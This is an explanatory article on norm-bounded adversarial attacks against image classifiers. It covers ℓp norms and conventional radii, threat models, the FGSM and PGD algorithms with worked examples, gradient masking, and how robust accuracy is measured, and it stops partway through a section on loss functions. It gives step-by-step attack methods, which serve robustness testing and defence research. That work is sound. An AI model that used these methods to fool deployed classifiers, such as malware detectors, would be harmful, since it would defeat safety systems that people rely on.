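# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks on images (FGSM and PGD) and what they say about real-world threats

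## Image classifiers, small changes to pixels and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In the most studied case, someone alters a photograph that the model labels correctly, but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Norm-bounded attacks may change every pixel, but only by a small, limited amount. Two of them have become standard tools for testing image classifiers: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps.

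### Images, classifiers and gradients

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and most code divides them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of tiny photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, has images 32 pixels square, so each one is a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values per image. ImageNet photographs fall into 1,000 classes and have 150,528 values each at the common size of 224 pixels square.

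A classifier turns x into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is, where θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

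Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Carrying the same calculation one stage further back gives the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), compares the two problems. Training adjusts θ to make L(θ, x, y) small, while an attack keeps θ fixed and uses a perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ to make L(θ, x + δ, y) large.

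### Norms and radii

The permitted set is nearly always a norm ball, the set of all perturbations of size at most a radius ε. Size can be measured in several ways. Suppose an image has only four values, on the 0 to 255 scale, and a perturbation raises the first by 8, lowers the second by 6 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (8, −6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 8 |
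| ℓ2 | the square root of the summed squares | √(64 + 36) = 10 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 14 |
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 2 |

Dividing the pixel values by 255 turns the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes into 0.031, 0.039 and 0.055. The ℓ0 count stays at 2, and it is not a true norm because it doesn't scale with the values. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every value by up to ε at once. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. An ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change a few values completely.

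A few radii have become conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. These values come from earlier work and were meant to be small enough that no perturbation inside the ball would change the true label. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the standard ℓ∞ benchmark on CIFAR-10. For MNIST the usual radius is ℓ∞ 0.3, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). That is about 76 levels out of 255, much larger than the other ℓ∞ radii, but MNIST pixels are close to binary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits after changes of this order. An ℓ∞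 radius above 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could then turn any image into uniform grey.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius (pixels from 0 to 1) | Greatest ℓ2 distance inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (224 pixels) | ℓ∞ | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.09 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 8.4 |

In the last column, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows less change than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 when the change is spread over the whole image. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The attacker can always reach that distance, because every pixel value can move by 8/255 in at least one direction and stay between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly lets each value change by only about 0.009, a little over two levels out of 255. But the same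 budget also allows a single value to change by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so a score for one is by itself little guide to the score for the other.

Perturbation limits are also hard to compare when papers use different scales. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 because they measure pixels from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks also normalise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and applying the limit after that step changes its size. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the normalised values allows a real change of only 2/255, so the model will look more robust than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images whose preprocessing left a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that figure can't be compared with a modern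 8/255 without conversion. It is safer to put the normalisation inside the classifier and state every limit for raw pixels between 0 and 1, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does.

### The attacker on paper

A norm and a radius define what the attacker can change, and a full threat model also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence needs a threat model even when its designers have no interest in security, because without one the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model also determines which attacks would refute the claim. If a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, someone who fools the model with a small ℓ∞ perturbation whose ℓ2 length is greater than 1.5 has learned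 something useful about the model but has not broken the defence.

The main division by goal is between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes this condition as C(x_adv) ≠ y, where C(x_adv) is the label given to the altered image and y is the correct one. A targeted attack needs C(x_adv) = y*, a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, because an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only changes the label from one terrier breed to another. In malware detection, an attacker wants only one kind of error, a malicious file classified as harmless.

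A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical. It acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. An older argument for studying them is Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse is not true.

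A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target's gradients. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and then applies it to the target. How well this works depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, then tested it against the same seven-step attack at ε = 8/255 with perturbations computed on different models. The network's accuracy was 87.3% without an attack. It fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when they were computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they were computed on a copy trained in the ordinary way. Reporting only the last figure would make the network seem much more robust than it is.

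The 87.3% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. The other percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test images it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated norm ball. These are estimates of the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no perturbation in the ball causes an error. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so it is impractical for large ones. When an attack fails on an image, another perturbation in the ball might still cause an error, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. When Mądry's group ran 20 steps instead of seven, the measured accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. Certified robustness gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation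 in the ball changes the label.

Some papers instead report an attack success rate, often counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The accuracy of the network above fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, so the success rate on those images is about 48%. Its robust accuracy is still 45.8%, not 52%, because robust accuracy is measured over all images, including those the model got wrong before the attack.

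*VanillaBench* (2026) tested published robust models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, their robust accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%, and their clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy ranged from 26% to 64%, and clean accuracy from 50% to 84%.

### Two papers from 2013

Attacks on classifiers predate deep networks. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli trace the first systematic attacks to work on linear spam filters, and recall a hope that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that hope in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). They described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, much as later work does. Their attack used gradient descent on the classifier's score, projecting the altered sample back whenever it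 moved more than a maximum distance from the original.

Their small demonstration on images used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, trained on 100 samples to tell 3s from 7s. The attack could change a digit by at most 5,000 grey levels in total (an ℓ1 limit), or about six levels per pixel on average. It turned a correctly classified 3 into an image that the classifier labelled a 7, though it only weakly resembled one.

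The main experiment tested attacks on a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to evade the linear classifier almost every time. Attackers without access to the detector's weights did nearly as well by using a surrogate trained on 100 files, which they labelled by querying the detector. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their gradients were close to zero over wide regions, which left the attack with no direction to follow. The attack made progress again once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known harmless files. This is an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them.

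In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether a network that generalises well also behaves smoothly very close to an image, as nearly everyone assumed. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, in ℓ2, such that the network labels x + r as l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) and searched over the constant c, which weights the perturbation's size against the loss. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients while keeping each value within fixed limits. FGSM and PGD instead limit the perturbation's size in advance and try to maximise the loss.

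The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network. They got AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet model, to classify pictures of assorted objects as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, under two levels out of 255. They measured distortion as a root mean square, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.065 reduced a small network with two hidden layers to 0% accuracy on its training images. Stronger random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused that network no errors, so the loss of accuracy depended on the direction of the change, and size alone explains very little of it.

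Szegedy and colleagues also found that the examples carried over to other networks. They split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.1% for clean images. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a strength of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of equal strength gave 2.7%. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's decision boundary, so it often fails to cross another's. The main finding is that the same direction of change can mislead both networks, which makes transfer attacks possible.

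### A probe or a model of a threat

The two papers also illustrate two uses of the same mathematics. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes between researchers who want to know how a system performs against real adversaries and those who want to understand its worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone would ever attack it.

An attack can be a useful test of a network even if no one would plausibly carry it out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. White-box access is good experimental practice in such a test, and a single small perturbation that flips the label is evidence that the network computes something different from what its clean accuracy suggested. Failure to find such a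 perturbation is weaker evidence, because the search only covers changes within the norm bound, and fog or an odd camera angle will generally fall outside it.

A claim about security also requires knowing who would attack, what they would gain, whether they can set pixel values directly, and whether a faint perturbation is their easiest method. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) warns that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing to do with real attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede this about the field's favourite example, the altered road sign, since few people stand to make money by crashing self-driving cars. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That assumption is reasonable, but they assert it without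 testing it, and measuring robust accuracy cannot settle it.

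## Making a one-step attack: the fast gradient sign method

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations by running a general-purpose optimiser for many steps on each image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with FGSM, a formula that needs only one gradient. FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the image throughout the norm ball. The worst perturbation for a linear function has a simple exact formula, so the attacker can calculate it directly and add it to the image.

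### From the gradient to the perturbation

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with entries g₁ to gₙ. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The whole perturbation is therefore

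δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient, because moving it costs the attacker nothing.

An ℓ2 limit constrains all the values together by requiring ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum g·δ can't exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this maximum only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) calls this the fast gradient method, without "sign", and uses it against neural networks that decode noisy transmissions.

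Both formulas follow from a more general rule, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives from Hölder's inequality. Under an ℓp limit, the largest possible value of g·δ is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget should spend all of it on the value with the largest gradient. Take an image of four values with gradient (4, −2, 2, 1):

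| Limit | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.03 × 9 = 0.27 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.06 | (0.048, −0.024, 0.024, 0.012) | 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.12 | (0.12, 0, 0, 0) | 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 |

The FGSM perturbation in the top row also fits inside the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, so the perturbations for those balls must do at least as well. They do so by changing the first value by more than 0.03.

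The dual norm of the gradient also roughly measures how vulnerable an image is, and *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses it to compare images. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the relationship on trained networks and found that vulnerability closely tracked the average gradient norm.

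### Valid pixels and chosen targets

Adding 0.03 to a pixel value of 0.99 gives a brightness that no image file can store. The attack therefore ends by clipping every value to the valid range:

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(g), 0, 1).

Clipping pixel values to the valid range only moves them back towards the original, so the result stays inside the ball. In an ℓ∞ attack, the clipped image is still the best answer to the linearised problem, because each value moves as far as it can in the direction that helps the attack. In an ℓ2 attack, clipping leaves part of the budget unused. Many papers leave clipping out of the printed formula, but code that omits it tests the model on images with invalid pixel values and can make the attack look stronger than it is. With an ε of 8/255, each altered value is still a whole number of levels, so saving the image in 8-bit form doesn't round the perturbation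 away.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label t and moves downhill:

x_adv = clip(x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)), 0, 1).

The minus sign is there because a lower loss for t means a higher probability for t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) set t to the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for each ImageNet image.

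### How many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it separates two classes with a score s(x) = w·x + b, where a positive score means the correct class. It takes CIFAR-10 images, and each of its 3,072 weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker moves every pixel value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

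Now suppose that each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random. The average shift is zero because the contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The attack is stronger than random changes by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. For random changes to have a standard deviation of 0.96, each pixel value would have to move by 1.74, more than its whole range.

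If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a drop of 0.96 takes the probability of the correct class from 60% to 36%, but it would not change the label of a confident prediction. Zhao also gives the distance from an image to a linear boundary, which in the ℓ∞ norm is |s(x)|/‖w‖₁. An image with a score of 0.5 is 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016 from the boundary, so changing each pixel value by just over four levels is enough to flip its label.

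Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, and concluded that it can grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights typically shrink like 1/√n as the number of inputs grows, so the shift should grow only like √n. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 one. If the weights stayed at 0.01, the same ε would shift the score by 47. If they were seven times smaller, it would shift the score by 6.7, while random noise would still shift it by only about 0.017. Larger inputs help the attacker in both cases, but this doesn't show how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from this linear effect.

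### The results of 2014

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, apart from the effect of clipping. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They then tried the attack on other models, including maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

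| Model | Images and ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | preprocessed CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The attack made the softmax classifier worse than random guessing, which has a 90% error rate on ten digits. The RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, also made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. Averaging twelve maxout networks didn't help much. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient and 87.9% when it used only one member's gradient. Training a maxout network on images with random ±ε noise left its error under attack at 86.2%, which fits the arithmetic of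 the linear example.

None of the models in the table had any defence, so the figures show only that a single step requiring little compute was enough to fool ordinary 2014 classifiers.

The paper's best-known figure uses a much smaller change. An FGSM step with ε = 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. This ε equals one level of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's input scale, so every pixel value changes by the least that the file format can record. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255 ≈ 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs evidently covered a range nearly twice as wide. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences this small, since digital images already discard anything finer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) later used a slower, stronger attack to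 fool the Inception v3 network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### What one step is still good for

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), evaluations with iterative attacks often use 1,000 or more such pairs per image. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, FGSM needs 10,000 pairs of passes, while an iterative attack using 1,000 pairs per image needs 10 million.

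*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass as well. Its method predicts the gradient from a hidden layer's activations with a linear formula, then takes the usual sign step. The prediction can be crude because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. In the linear example above, an attacker who got three-quarters of the signs right would still shift the score by 0.48, half the full effect.

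FGSM is a useful first test because it is fast. If it changes the network's label for an image, that proves the image has an adversarial example within the ball. A developer can also check the attack code by running it on an undefended network. If accuracy hardly falls at a standard radius, the most likely cause is a mistake in the code, such as a wrong sign or a perturbation limit on the wrong scale. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing FGSM with an iterative attack at the same radius. If the iterative attack does worse, it probably contains an error.

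FGSM perturbations also transfer well to other models, and Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step perturbations did so more reliably than iterative ones. FGSM is used in fast adversarial training, where each attack must take little compute because training repeats it millions of times. *SORA* (2026) describes a common recipe at ε = 8/255, which adds uniform random noise to the image, takes an FGSM step of 10/255 and then brings the result back inside the ball.

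### When the loss is not close to linear

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and jumps straight to a corner of the ball. If the loss curves on the way, that corner may be harmless while other points in the ball cause errors. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) says that FGSM efficiently generates worst-case samples, but this is true only of the linearised loss.

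Kurakin and colleagues compared two Inception v3 networks on ImageNet, one trained ordinarily and one trained on one-step adversarial examples. They attacked both with the least-likely class as the target. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly, with ε in levels out of 255. Without an attack, both networks labelled about 78% of images correctly.

| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
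|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary, many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on one-step examples, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained on one-step examples, many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At ε = 8, the trained network's accuracy was 74.5% under the one-step attack and 3.0% under the many-step attack. Someone who ran only the one-step test would have concluded that the defence had nearly solved the problem. Even the ordinary network's accuracy under the one-step attack rises between ε = 8 and ε = 16, which is a warning sign. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

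Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can lower the loss on one-step examples either by making the network robust or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer points towards damaging perturbations. They found the second outcome, a form of gradient masking, in the network that Kurakin's group had trained. At ε = 16/256, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when they used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step before computing the gradient. Two gradient steps without the random start reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the original image. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network produced an error rate of 36.3%, also higher than that of the one-step white-box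 attack.

Adding a random start makes the attack better, but resisting it doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples made with a random start. The network labelled over 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy was 18.0% under a 20-step attack.

Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples could be much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and they concluded that the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and recommended using the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

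A tester can also measure the curvature directly. One measure, which *SORA* attributes to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the linearisation error, the gap between a network's real output and its linear approximation, and warns that a defence that increases this gap may stop one-step attacks without making the model more robust. A tester running FGSM can make a similar check with one more forward pass, by comparing the actual rise in the loss with the predicted ε‖g‖₁. A large gap means that the attack's main assumption has failed on that image, but a small gap is less informative because it describes only one corner of the ball.

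## Making a multi-step attack: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles a curved loss by taking a short step, computing the gradient again at the new image, and repeating. If a step takes the image outside the norm ball, PGD projects it back to the nearest point in the ball. It is called "descent" by convention, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

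### The algorithm

In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x with label y, an untargeted attack works like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Clip every value to within ε of its original value, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
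5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Start again from a new random point, for R runs in total. The image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly after every run.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y))),

where Π is the projection. In ℓ∞ the projection is plain clipping, and it has to use the original image. Code that clips around the current image lets the perturbation grow by α at every step and leave the ball.

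In an ℓ2 attack, step 3 adds α g/‖g‖₂ instead, and the projection rescales the perturbation if its length exceeds ε. With ε = 0.5, PGD shortens a perturbation of length 0.6 by multiplying every entry by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. In either norm, targeted PGD uses the target label and reverses the sign of the step, as targeted FGSM does.

Neither version uses the size of the gradient, so α alone sets the step length. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that nearly all of the best ones normalise the gradient in a similar way.

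Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the forerunner of PGD, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) as an extension of FGSM. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step. With ε on the same scale, it takes min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose this number by rule of thumb, because it was enough to reach the edge of the ball without making the experiments too slow. Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD differs mainly in its random start.

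### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two values, and changing them by a and b changes the loss by

a + 0.02b − 5ab.

The last term makes the loss nonlinear and lowers it when both values move in the same direction. The gradient is (1 − 5b, 0.02 − 5a), which equals (1, 0.02) at the original image. Both entries are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to (0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.102 there, but it actually rises by 0.1 + 0.002 − 0.05 = 0.052.

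PGD with α = 0.025, starting at zero to keep the example simple, takes this path:

| Step | (a, b) | Change in loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.02) |
| 1 | (0.025, 0.025) | 0.022 | (0.875, −0.105) |
| 2 | (0.05, 0) | 0.050 | (1, −0.23) |
| 3 | (0.075, −0.025) | 0.084 | (1.125, −0.355) |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.05) | 0.124 | (1.25, −0.48) |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.075) | 0.136 | (1.375, −0.48) |
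| 6 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.148 | (1.5, −0.48) |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. At the new point, the second entry of the gradient is negative, so b reverses direction. Step 5 would take a to 0.125, so the projection returns it to 0.1. From step 6 on, every step ends at the same corner. The final rise is 0.148, almost three times what FGSM achieved, and no other point in the ball gives a larger one.

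### Step size, steps and restarts

The step size α multiplied by the number of steps K should be at least 2ε, because a value that starts at one edge of its range must travel 2ε to reach the other. A common rule is α = 2.5ε/K, which leaves a little spare travel for changes of direction. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses this rule with ten steps, so each step is ε/4, as in the example. The paper gives a weaker reason for the rule, which is that the attack then hits the projection at every step. In the example, this first happens at step 5. Even with the spare travel, ten steps are not always enough. From the least favourable corner, (−0.1, 0.1), the example needs 13 steps, and after ten the loss has risen by only 0.112.

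Mądry's group used seven steps of 2/255 to train their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, and 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, less than the 0.6 (2ε) needed to cross the full width of the ε-ball, but most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and can only move in one direction, by at most 0.3.

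Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next one). A step size of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The largest step size, 2ε, moves every pixel to an edge of its allowed range at each step, and it worked best mainly on models with gradient masking. Since nobody knows in advance whether a model has gradient masking, it makes sense to try more than one step size. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs both ε/4 and ε/10 and keeps the more damaging result.

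Any fixed step size is a compromise, because a step long enough to cross the ball is too coarse for the final adjustments. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was very small, and a very small step size did not give better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. None of the top-ranked attacks in *AttackBench* uses a fixed step size, and AutoAttack's version of PGD halves the step size when progress stalls.

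A tester can plot the average loss against the step number to see whether an attack has had enough steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) did this for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and found that the loss stopped rising before the last of 20 steps. But two networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar loss curves. A flat curve means this attack has stopped making progress, though a better one might still succeed.

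The loss can also fall from one step to the next, so an attack may pass through a misclassified image and end on one the network classifies correctly. The code should return the best image it has found, but Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last one.

Restarts help when the ball contains several local maxima, points from which every small move within the ball lowers the loss. Suppose the loss change in the example were 0.3a + 0.02b − 5ab. PGD from the original image would still reach (0.1, −0.1), where the loss has risen by 0.078. A run starting from (−0.08, 0.08) would go to (−0.1, 0.1) and stay there, with a rise of only 0.022. Several random starts make it less likely that every run ends at one of the lower maxima.

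The effect of adding restarts or steps varies in practice. *MemLoss* (2025) found that more of either lowered the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 model only slightly. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* ranked 20 image encoders by a measure based on ten-step PGD, and the ranking hardly changed between one restart and five, with a rank correlation above 0.97. Every model's accuracy could still fall by a similar amount without changing the ranking, though. Restarts also multiply the computation, so 20 steps with five restarts take 100 gradient computations per image.

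### Which loss to maximise

Most PGD attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss. Let z_i be the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and p_i the probability it computes from the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other p_i are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Taking the sign makes up for small gradients, but if 32-bit arithmetic rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model where almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. Dividing all its logits by a constant didn't change any predicted labels, but the same attack then found far more adversarial examples.

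The usual alternative is the margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

max(z_i over i ≠ y) − z_y.

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD with several losses on 29 of the most robust published models. On CIFAR-10, the margin loss typically gave a robust accuracy about two points lower than cross-entropy did, and for one model it gave 69.5% instead of 75.0%. On ImageNet, the largest gap was nearly eight points, but cross-entropy gave slightly lower accuracy for three of the eleven models. Their own loss, which uses probabilities instead of logits, gave the lowest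 accuracy on all 29.

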